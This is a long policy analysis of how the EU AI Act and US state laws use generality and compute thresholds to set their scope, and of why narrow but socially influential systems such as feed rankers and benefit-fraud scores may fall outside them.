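# Why generality-based AI thresholds can miss narrow systems with strong social influence

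## How AI laws decide which systems to cover

AI laws cover only some software, and they treat some AI systems more strictly than others. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, and a newer group of US state laws place some of their heaviest duties on developers of the largest and most capable models. These developers may have to test a model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, even if hardly anyone uses the model. None of those duties apply to a small scoring program that a benefits office runs on thousands of claims, although its output may determine who gets paid that month. Other duties may apply to the program under a different part of the law, depending on facts that have little to do with how powerful it is.

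### Models, systems and who answers for them

Regulators distinguish an AI model from the AI system around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hundreds of academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents, and proposed workable definitions of both terms for today's neural networks. The model is the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them). The system is the model plus everything else, including the interface that receives inputs and delivers outputs. ChatGPT, for example, was a system that used the model GPT-3.5.

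*Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and can infer from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It also defines a general-purpose AI model, but not an AI model in general.

The distinction between a model and a system matters because it affects who is liable and who has legal duties. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat application of producing obscene material. The court faulted them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components they had added at the system level led the model to produce the material.

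In the EU, most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for something other than private purposes. If a software firm sells a claims-scoring program to a city, the firm is the provider and the city is the deployer. A city that writes and uses its own program is both. After a sale, someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, in commentaries on legal definitions of AI for Aspen Digital, cite an example from Claire Boine and David Rolnick in which a teacher grades pupils with a language model and it is unclear whether the teacher or the school has become a provider.

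### Seven kinds of scope trigger

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) separates a law's material scope (what it regulates) from its personal scope (whom it regulates). Both depend on some fact about the system, the model or the company, called a scope trigger. When that fact is a number, the trigger is a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule in which a quantity is compared with a set value and whoever exceeds it gets more scrutiny. US banking law singles out banks with $250 billion or more in assets in the same way.

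The most basic trigger is whether the software uses AI methods at all. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act listed those methods in an annex, and *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that the list would classify almost all existing software as AI. The final Act depends instead on whether a system can infer. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts, a spam filter that learned from labelled emails is an AI system, and so is an expert system that reasons from knowledge specialists encoded. Ordinary spreadsheets, classical chess programs, forecasts that only repeat a past average, and software that only executes rules people wrote are not. A benefits program that only applies rules officials wrote by hand is therefore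 outside the AI Act, however many claims it decides.

Generality is the range of distinct tasks a model can perform competently, and large language models have a wide range. Lenhart and colleagues report that the Commission does not classify a model that only transcribes speech as general-purpose, even when its training was very large.

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The EU AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for danger. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model enters the top tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps by which training compute is measured.

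Laws can also cover a system based on its intended use, regardless of its underlying technology. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents define that use. In examples published by the European Commission, a system that flags sickness-benefit applications for a fraud check is high-risk, while one that only determines which office should assess an application is not, even though both could process the same claims.

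Some laws set thresholds by reach, or how many people use a service. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms rather than AI specifically, imposes extra scrutiny on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU. Other rules use the developer's size. For example, US rules on recording workplace injuries partly exempt firms with at most ten employees. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautions against applying ordinary size tests to AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had relatively few employees when the report was written, so a headcount rule could miss them while covering a large manufacturer that was only trying AI out.

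### Why legislators settle for proxies

None of these seven facts is itself harm. The AI Act defines risk in the usual way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a legislator could in principle set a threshold on that basis. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) uses "risk threshold" only for thresholds of that kind, and concludes that the Act's risk categories do not qualify. "High-risk" in the Act is a legal label for certain uses and products, applied without computing a risk score.

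Someone has to know the relevant quantity in time to act on it. A developer can estimate training compute when budgeting, before training starts. Test results exist only once there is a model to test. Effects on the public appear only after release, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that by then it is hard to require good practice in handling the training data. The quantity also needs an agreed method of measurement, and outsiders should be able to check it. Under an earlier AI rule in New York, companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and many showed no sign of complying. Relying on intended use has some of the same weakness, because the provider writes the documents that establish it.

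So legislators pick a proxy that is easy to check and that they hope correlates with the harm, and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. Schuett gives the standard definitions of the two errors. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that need no regulation in light of its objective (false positives), and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases it should have covered (false negatives). Both errors are judged against the rule's own objective, so a rule against bioweapons is not under-inclusive merely for failing to stop unfair lending.

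Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, illustrate both errors with compute thresholds. Such a threshold may miss misinformation bots, which do damage with modest resources, and may cover climate models, which are harmless but need enormous amounts of computing. The misinformation example applies fully in the EU, but the climate example is weaker there because the 10^25 FLOP line applies only to general-purpose models, and a pure climate model presumably isn't one.

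Lowering a threshold usually reduces false negatives and increases false positives, but only if the quantity it measures is related to the harm. Fitting a scoring model with 50 inputs to 100,000 past claims, in 100 passes over the data, takes roughly 2 × 10^9 operations. The EU line is about five thousand trillion times higher, so no adjustment that a legislature would seriously consider could bring the model under the law. The legislators drew the line with general-purpose models in mind. In a recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they wrote that thresholds should be strong predictors of such a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, though they allowed that the number of users might also count.

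More error is tolerable when the duty a threshold triggers is light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds for this reason. If crossing the line only means registering with the government, a false positive leads to some needless paperwork, and there may be no other tenable proxy until public agencies can evaluate risk well. Wang and colleagues are stricter, and would allow technical proxies only where rules aimed at uses and consequences are impractical, where the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and where the benefits outweigh the harm the rule does. The California working group takes a position in between, with compute as an easy first filter but never the only test. None of the three proposes using compute to find small systems that do harm.

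### The two tracks of the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities (European Parliament briefing, *AI Act*, 2025, updated by the Parliament's research service in October 2026).

The EU AI Act's rules for systems depend mostly on how a system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring. The next tier, high-risk systems, covers AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding on public benefits. Some other systems have only transparency duties. The rest have no obligations under the Act, and the Commission expects this group to include the vast majority of AI systems.

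The models track covers models that are general-purpose. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the top tier, must also evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. According to the European Commission, only a handful of companies develop such models. When a general-purpose model is part of a high-risk system, both sets of rules apply.

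The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to follow in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, even benefits software that clearly belongs on the list does not have to meet the high-risk requirements.

The models track was a late addition. When the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, the whole design was based on what a system was for. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that this caused difficulty because risk categories depend on a system's purpose, and a general-purpose system by definition has no particular one.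 The European Parliament responded in June 2023 with a text that covered foundation models, then the term for large models that others adapt to many tasks, and it wanted public disclosures for all of them. The Council, which represents the member states, preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct because it was concerned for young European firms. The Commission proposed tiers, with more duties for the most capable models. On 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session, negotiators reached an agreement that kept the tiers.

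California's SB 53 and similar US state laws regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. The laws combine a compute threshold with a company revenue test.

Under the EU compromise, Article 3 of the AI Act ties "systemic risk" to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, so a system built on a small, specialised model cannot pose systemic risk in the Act's sense, however much it affects society. Lenhart and colleagues note that discrimination, manipulative design and plain error were present in algorithmic decision systems decades before this definition was written. The Act's rules for general-purpose models don't cover such systems, so any duty under the Act has to come from its rules about use. This leaves open whether a system can fall below every generality trigger, strongly influence what people believe, choose or receive, and also escape the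 use-based rules.

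## What makes a narrow system socially influential

Whether a narrow system can be influential and still fall outside the rules depends partly on what "narrow" and "influential" mean. Writers on AI use "narrow" in at least three senses, and a system can be narrow in one sense and general in another.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

A model may be able to do only one task. Wang and colleagues describe how developers build such models. Developers start with a task and training data that pair each input with the right answer, such as past benefit claims labeled as fraudulent or not. They fit a model that reproduces those answers and hope it will do as well on new cases. To use the model for something else, they usually have to rebuild it from scratch.

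A general model may also be used for only one job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, gives the example of a company whose customer-service chatbot runs on another company's general-purpose system. Customers may ask only about their orders, but the underlying model could also write code. Wang and colleagues count a general model as general-purpose even after a developer has fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of data) to make a single kind of prediction. The fine-tuned model still relies on the internal representation of language that lets it do many other things.

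A narrow system may do several tasks within one domain. A self-driving car plans routes, avoids obstacles and follows traffic rules, all as part of driving. How general such a system is depends on how broadly one defines a domain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI, because people can adapt such models to predict how proteins interact or to design new peptides. Someone who treats molecular biology as a single domain would call it narrow.

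Counting tasks is no easier than counting domains. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, imagine a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction" (guessing the next fragment of text), and the model looks less general with each description. They choose to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. By that count, a system that only recommends content is specialised, even if it has trillions of parameters. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) raised the same difficulty while the AI Act was still a draft. Regulators would have to define what makes two tasks distinct before they could tell general-purpose systems from others.

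*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) defines a system as narrow if people have to retune it whenever its circumstances change, however many tasks it can do. Under that definition, most of today's large models are narrow. The definition is useful for assessing how independently a system adapts, but the AI Act and the US frontier laws don't base their thresholds on it.

From here on, a narrow system is one built or deployed for one task or a few related tasks, whatever model it uses. The claims-scoring program and the customer-service chatbot both qualify. If the chatbot runs on a model above the EU's compute threshold, the model's developer has the heaviest duties under the EU's rules for models, but the company that runs the chatbot has none of those duties.

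### Breadth of tasks and breadth of effect

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI agents (systems that pursue goals with limited outside control) from 0 to 5 on separate scales for generality and efficacy. Efficacy is an agent's ability to affect its surroundings. An agent that acts directly on the physical world scores higher on efficacy than one whose output people have to act on.

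| System | Generality | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 1 | 1 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 2 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools | 3 | 3 |

The car is less general than either language model and has more effect on its surroundings. These are two researchers' judgements about four systems, so they show that a less general system can have more effect, but not how often this happens. Efficacy is also an imperfect proxy for social influence, because the scale doesn't include the number of people affected. A feed ranker works only through what people read, so it would tend to score below the car, although it may reach far more people. However, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that efficacy rises sharply when a company builds an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users.

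They also think that highly specialised agents are unlikely to cause effects across several sectors at once. That seems right, and it is a reason to expect general models to matter more on average. But a system can matter a great deal within one sector. A program that decides every welfare claim in a country operates only in welfare, but its decisions may leave families unable to pay the rent. Neither a system's breadth nor the size of its effect determines the other, though the two may well be correlated.

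### Persuasive influence

Social influence is a system's effect on what people believe, choose, receive or must do, across everyone it reaches. It is persuasive when it changes beliefs or choices, as when a chatbot talks someone out of voting. It is administrative when it changes what people receive or must do. For example, a program can stop a payment without having to convince the claimant of anything.

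Persuasive influence in this sense is broader than persuasion as philosophers use the word. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) reserve "persuasion" for offering people reasons they can evaluate. Coercion means restricting someone's options until only one is reasonable. Both happen in the open. Manipulation, on their account, means intentionally and covertly influencing a decision by targeting and exploiting a weakness in how the person decides.

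Lying is one way to manipulate people, since it plants a false belief. A manipulator can also play on guilt or desire, or frame true information so that people draw the wrong conclusion. Nudges, which change the setting of a choice to influence it, are only sometimes manipulative. Susser and colleagues don't regard a nutrition label as manipulative, because it helps people reflect. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is manipulative, though the benefit may justify it.

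Susser and colleagues think digital services are especially suited to manipulation, because they record behaviour in detail and can respond by changing what each person sees. They cite a 2017 Australian newspaper report, based on internal Facebook documents, that the company could tell when teenage users felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertising at teenagers, but didn't deny that it could.

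Some dispute that manipulation has to be hidden, since an open guilt trip can also seem manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who notices the pressure can take it into account when deciding. For AI systems, requiring intent is probably the bigger problem. Suppose engineers train a feed ranker to keep people reading, and the ranker learns that angry posts do this well. Readers may become more hostile to the other party without anyone having intended it, and a ban on intentional manipulation would not cover this. A system's influence also doesn't show that it is harmful, since a chatbot that changes a million minds by giving accurate reasons may have done nothing wrong.

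### Administrative influence

Software began taking over administrative decisions decades ago. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this happened in the Dutch student grant system. Officials used to judge each applicant personally. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The agency began to mechanise in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided alone, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Ten years later, the agency was starting to do without the staff who typed in the forms, because applicants were entering their own data.

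Bovens and Zouridis describe a shift from street-level to screen-level to system-level bureaucracy. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials who meet the public decide individual cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but a computer does most of the assessment. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles routine cases, and the people with discretion are the ones who design the system. Their interpretation of a vague legal term applies to everyone at once. Dutch designers, for example, had to turn the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, and the administrative court rejected their interpretation.

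Automation had advantages. The software applied the same test whether or not a student owned a car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research on similar agencies that found the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. But automation also left less room for exceptions. A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if a traffic sign had been missing, but the law no longer allowed this under the automated system that began in 1990.

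As Bovens and Zouridis describe them, these programs mostly executed rules that people had written, so they would probably fall outside the AI Act.

Wide use can also make an arbitrary rule much more harmful. Philosophers who study automated hiring have argued this with cases like the following. Suppose one employer rejects everyone from a certain college for no good reason. That is a poor way to hire, but the graduates can apply elsewhere, and it isn't obvious that the employer has wronged them. Now suppose a screening program learns the same rule from its training data, and nearly every employer uses the program. The rule is no more arbitrary than before, but the graduates now have almost nowhere else to apply. The program could still pass standard tests of fairness between races or sexes, because the people it excludes need not belong to any protected group. Competition between vendors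 may not solve the problem, since models trained on the same data can reject the same applicants.

### What influence depends on

A system's influence depends on how many people use it or are subject to it, how much it changes for each of them, and how much weight its output has in the decision. The Dutch officials who pressed a button gave the computer's proposal almost full weight, while an official who reads a score as one item among many may give it very little. An agency could measure that weight by altering the score in a sample of test cases and counting how often the decision changes.

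A system's influence also depends on how easily people can avoid or contest its results. A reader can close an app, but someone claiming benefits can't go to a rival benefits office. The last factor is how easily the effects can be reversed. An agency can pay arrears after a mistake, but by then the claimant may have lost a home.

The EU AI Act already contains a list much like this one. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The criteria, in the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include how intense the harm is and whether it could affect many people, whether those people can reasonably opt out, any imbalance of power between them and the deployer, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. None of these criteria refers to generality or compute. However, the Commission can add a use only if it belongs to an area already on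 the list.

Reach can easily outweigh the effect on each person. As an invented illustration, suppose a platform's feed shifts support for a party by 0.5 percentage points among 40 million users, and a chatbot shifts it by 10 points among 100,000 users:

- Feed: 40,000,000 × 0.005 = 200,000 changed minds
- Chatbot: 100,000 × 0.10 = 10,000 changed minds

The chatbot is 20 times as persuasive per person, but the feed reaches 400 times as many people, so the feed changes 20 times as many minds. Even if the chatbot persuaded every one of its users, it would change only half as many minds as the feed.

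The feed's effect would also be much harder to detect. Suppose support starts at 50 per cent and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need about 400 people in each of two groups to detect the 10-point shift, but about 157,000 in each to detect the 0.5-point shift. An experiment with a few thousand participants could easily miss the effect of a feed that changes 200,000 minds.

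This arithmetic counts only net changes. If the feed moved 5.5 per cent of users towards the party and 5 per cent away from it, the net shift would still be half a point, but 4.2 million people would have changed their minds. The arithmetic also does not distinguish a change that lasts a day from one that lasts for years, and it leaves out anyone whom the users go on to convince. It leaves out location too, although 10,000 votes in one close district may matter more than 200,000 spread across a country.

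Counting the people affected is not enough to compare persuasive influence with administrative influence. It makes little sense to say that 10,000 households losing their rent money is a twentieth as important as 200,000 people coming to prefer another party. For a benefits system, it is probably more informative to measure how much money is withheld, for how many months, and how often the same people are affected.

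### Six test cases

Six systems that differ in breadth and in influence can serve as tests for any proposed scope trigger:

- a benefit-fraud score, from a small model that picks out welfare claims for investigation;
- a platform feed ranker, which chooses the order of posts for tens of millions of people;
- a small model tuned to persuade, which a campaign has fine-tuned on political messages;
- a companion chatbot, which a company builds on a general model and offers as a friend or partner;
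- a voter-advice questionnaire with fixed scoring, which matches people's answers to party positions by a formula that its designers wrote;
- a frontier model used by a few researchers, which is highly general and took enormous compute to train.

The frontier model, included as a control, is above the thresholds but has almost no social influence while so few people use it. It is still not a false positive, because legislators set the thresholds with dangerous capabilities in mind. The questionnaire may affect how people vote, but with fixed scoring it is probably not an AI system under the Commission's guidelines. If it turns out to be as influential as the others, changing the generality thresholds would not be enough to cover it.

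### The argument and the first objections

The argument that generality-based thresholds miss influential narrow systems has four premises and a conclusion. Each has an obvious first objection.

1. The thresholds respond to breadth or compute. *Objection:* the European Commission can also designate a model below the compute line, and may consider how many users it has.
2. Social influence does not depend closely on breadth or compute. *Objection:* more capable models may be more persuasive, and general ones may attract more users.
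3. Influential narrow systems exist. *Objection:* their effects may be small or short-lived, and officials might have made the same decisions without the software.
4. Other rules leave some of these systems uncovered. *Objection:* the AI Act's high-risk list, data protection law, discrimination law and the Digital Services Act can all apply to a system however narrow it is.
5. So oversight built on these thresholds misses them. *Objection:* legislators may have deliberately left such systems to other rules, which would be a division of labour and not a mistake.

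If influential narrow systems exist, thresholds based only on breadth or compute miss them, whether or not other laws apply. People lack protection only if those same systems are also not covered by other laws. Finding one influential system that is already strictly regulated and another that is unregulated but affects hardly anyone would not show that people lack protection.

Every proxy is sometimes wrong, so a few exceptions are by themselves only weak evidence against thresholds based on breadth or compute. The case against these thresholds also requires influence to be so loosely related to breadth and compute that the thresholds miss many influential systems, or a few that do serious harm.

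## How EU law defines and measures generality

The AI Act's rules for models apply only to those that count as general-purpose. The first premise, that the thresholds respond to breadth or compute, therefore depends on how the Act defines a general-purpose model. The definition is a single sentence in Article 3(63), and it is vague enough that the European Commission later added a number to make it usable.

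### The definition, element by element

In the European Commission's online text, Article 3(63) sets three conditions for an AI model to be general-purpose:

- it "displays significant generality";
- it is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks";
- developers can build it into a variety of downstream systems, meaning products that use the model as a component.

The rest of the sentence covers secondary points. It mentions models trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, where the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a model learns to predict the next word of a text. The words "including where" make this an example, not a condition. The definition applies however the provider puts the model on the market, but it exempts models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release.

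The condition about downstream systems excludes very little, since almost any model could go into several products. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, mentions one possible exception, in which a developer might use cryptography to lock a general model into a single device. Whether a model counts as general-purpose therefore depends mostly on the other two conditions, and it isn't clear what "significant generality" requires beyond the ability to perform a wide range of tasks.

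The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, partly clarify which models count as general. Recital 98, which the European Commission quotes in its questions and answers on the Act, treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, but it doesn't specify how much data is enough. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example because they can generate text, audio, images or video flexibly enough for many tasks. Neither recital defines a task.

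### What counts as a task, and as doing it competently

The number of tasks a model can do depends heavily on the list used to count them. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* compares several lists. O\*NET, a US database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements, which treat "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks. It also has a shorter list of 300 work activities. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks. One proposal from the drafting period would have called a system general-purpose if it could do ten or more tasks from an official EU list. No such list existed, and it would have needed continual updating.

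Competence is no easier to define. A crude autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but it would do so badly, so a regulator has to decide how well a model must perform a task for it to count. Under Article 3(63), a model that translates passably among 100 languages could be said to perform one task, 9,900 tasks (one for each ordered pair of languages), or none if the standard is a professional translator.

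Similarly vague wording in an earlier draft had already confused companies, and it may have been broad enough to cover simple linear regression. In a 2022 survey, 45 per cent of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose, and another 13 per cent weren't sure.

### The Commission's compute criterion

In July 2025, two weeks before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, the European Commission published its interpretation of them in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but only the Commission enforces the rules, and it intends to follow this interpretation when it does.

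The Commission starts by ruling out a list of tasks. General-purpose models have too many abilities and uses, in its view, for anyone to write down which ones a model needs. It also wants a test that is simple to check, because many developers have to work out whether the rules apply to them. It therefore uses an "indicative criterion" with two parts. A model should count as general-purpose if:

- its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, and
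- it can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text.

Compute combines the two quantities in Recital 98, the size of the model and the amount of data. For a common type of language model, the Commission gives the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes in training. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

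The compute threshold and Recital 98 sometimes give different results. One language model in the Commission's annex has 3.8 billion parameters, nearly four times the number in Recital 98, but it processed 3.3 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute just below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it processed 36 trillion tokens.

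The Commission included language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video models usually do fewer things, but it included those that work from text descriptions because they can produce many different pictures and clips.

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure, based on the compute developers typically used to train models with a billion parameters. Academic groups and non-profits had trained several of the models behind that figure purely for research, and the Commission later decided that these were not representative of what the Act should cover. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, points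 out that the threshold's legal effect also became weaker. Under the draft, the AI Office would have presumed that a model over the threshold was general-purpose unless there was evidence to the contrary, whereas the final version treats crossing the threshold only as an indication that the model is general-purpose.

Even at 10^23 FLOP, the criterion could cover many models. According to The Stack's news report on the guidelines, *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute, and possibly another 126.

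The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but the most suitable one for now. The AI Office considered benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) but found them too immature to classify models reliably. The final guidelines leave open the possibility of using them later.

### Exceptions in both directions

The Commission allows exceptions because the proxy is imperfect. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that doesn't meet it is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range. Most of the Commission's examples are of the first kind.

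| Example | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad web text | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Language model that does few tasks competently | 10^22 | No | No |
| Speech transcription | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Music from text prompts with lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Raising the resolution of images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |
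| Weather modelling | 10^24 | No | No |

The transcription model meets both parts of the criterion because it produces text and its training compute is ten times the threshold. But if all it can do well is turn speech into text, it stays outside the definition, however much compute is used to train it.

The example of a model that sharpens photographs is odd, because the criterion mentions only images made from text, and sharpening needs no text. The example may be left over from the draft guidelines, whose criterion covered image generation of any kind. The draft also suggested that a model able to write only code might not count as general-purpose. In the final guidelines, the Commission counts code as text and drops that example, so the status of coding models is less clear.

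None of the examples shows a model that fails the criterion but still counts as general-purpose. Such an example would be more useful to anyone worried about small models, and without one developers have little guidance. The exceptions also require deciding whether a set of tasks is "narrow", a question the compute figure was supposed to avoid. The answer is obvious for transcription and chess, but a model that drafts, translates and summarises only political messages could be classified either way.

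The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when technology or experience requires it. At the end of July 2026, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10^23 FLOP, and none of the amendments it lists from the Digital Omnibus, that summer's amending law, changes the definition. Classification has had more serious consequences since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

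### A feed ranker and a fraud score under the test

A platform's feed ranker trained with 10^24 FLOP would still not meet the criterion, because it puts posts in order and does not generate language, images or video. The exception for models with a wide range of tasks would not cover it either, because its one task is to predict what will keep each user reading. Going by the chess and weather examples, the Commission would exclude the ranker however much compute went into it.

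The benefit-fraud score meets none of the criteria for generality. The compute threshold is fifty trillion times the compute used to train the small model in the earlier example. The model outputs a number and performs one task.

Neither result depends on the number of people affected. If a benefits office extends the score from one town to the whole country, or starts stopping payments automatically instead of sending an investigator, the model's compute, output and range of tasks stay the same, and so does its classification. But an unrelated skill could change the classification. If the developer rebuilt the score on a large language model that could also translate and write poems, that model would be general-purpose, even if the office used it only to produce the same scores.

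A platform that ranks posts with a language model it trained itself and never sold could still count as having placed that model on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a company can do so merely by using a model internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies that a model they never release publicly may still fall under the Act. At this stage, effects on people help decide only whether a general model has reached the market, and they cannot make a narrow model general. The number of users becomes relevant later, when the Commission considers whether a general-purpose model belongs in the top tier.

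### Measuring generality directly

A better measure of generality than compute might classify these systems differently. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* considers four alternatives: counting a system's tasks, testing how well it does them, testing how easily it adapts to new ones, and looking for abilities that appear unplanned as models grow. Testing adaptability works well for finding general models inside narrow products. For example, the fantasy role-playing game AI Dungeon ran on the language model GPT-3, and with the right prompts, players could get it to do the other things GPT-3 could do. A face-recognition system has no such hidden abilities, so this test would still classify it as narrow.

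Burden and colleagues have come closest to a test that a regulator could run. They start from 14 cognitive abilities, drawn partly from research on human intelligence, and choose the four they consider most relevant: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They accept that others might reasonably choose differently. The ten they leave out include communication and "mind modelling and social interaction", which seem the most relevant to persuasion.

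The test has four steps:

1. The evaluator decides exactly what to test, including any tools, such as web search, that the model may use.
2. The evaluator excludes models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, whether as text, as speech or through a few worked examples.
3. The model answers questions from a set of more than 16,000. A language model has already rated how much of each ability every question demands. The model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.
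4. The evaluator combines the scores into one measure of generality, either by averaging them or by counting how many reach a set level.

Burden and colleagues also propose tying the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3. This is impractical to test at higher levels, because confirming that only one person in 100,000 can answer a question would take about 100,000 participants. They suggest extrapolating from easier questions instead.

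The type of average matters for models with uneven scores. A model that scores 6, 6, 2 and 2 has an ordinary average of 4 but a harmonic mean of 3, because the harmonic mean penalises weak scores. In practice, the language models examined had fairly even scores, so the choice of average made little difference, while the cut-off made much more difference.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 |
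| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 3.73 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 1.61 |

Burden and colleagues don't prescribe a cut-off, but they think 4.0 matches what users and experts regard as general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. But in their own averages, GPT-4o falls just short of 4.0, as does the largest Llama model, while a DeepSeek model with only 14 billion parameters passes. GPT-3.5-Turbo, from the model family behind the first version of ChatGPT, would fail even at 3.0. That would be a strange result, since ChatGPT was the reason legislators wrote rules for such models. Measuring generality directly is closer to what the definition is about, but someone still has to choose a number, and the choice looks no less arbitrary than 10^23.

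It would not bring in either of the two influential systems, the feed ranker and the fraud score. Neither can take instructions, so the evaluator would exclude both at step 2, before asking any questions. Adding social interaction to the list of abilities would not change this, and it would measure how well a model understands people rather than how many people the model affects.

The small model tuned to persuade might be more likely to escape classification as general-purpose under Burden and colleagues' test than under the Commission's. The Commission's annex includes a language model with a billion parameters and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, which exceeds the Commission's compute threshold. The Llama model of that size scores 1.61, far below any cut-off that Burden and colleagues discuss. Fine-tuning a similar model on political messages probably wouldn't improve its logic or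 arithmetic much. The frontier model with a handful of users would count as general-purpose under both tests.

### What the definition is for

Leaving influence out of the definition may not be a flaw if the definition serves another purpose. The reason the European Commission gives in its guidelines is that companies further down the supply chain build general-purpose models into a wide range of products, and need to understand those models to integrate them and meet their own duties. The Commission lists what the provider must tell these companies, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and the origin of its training data.

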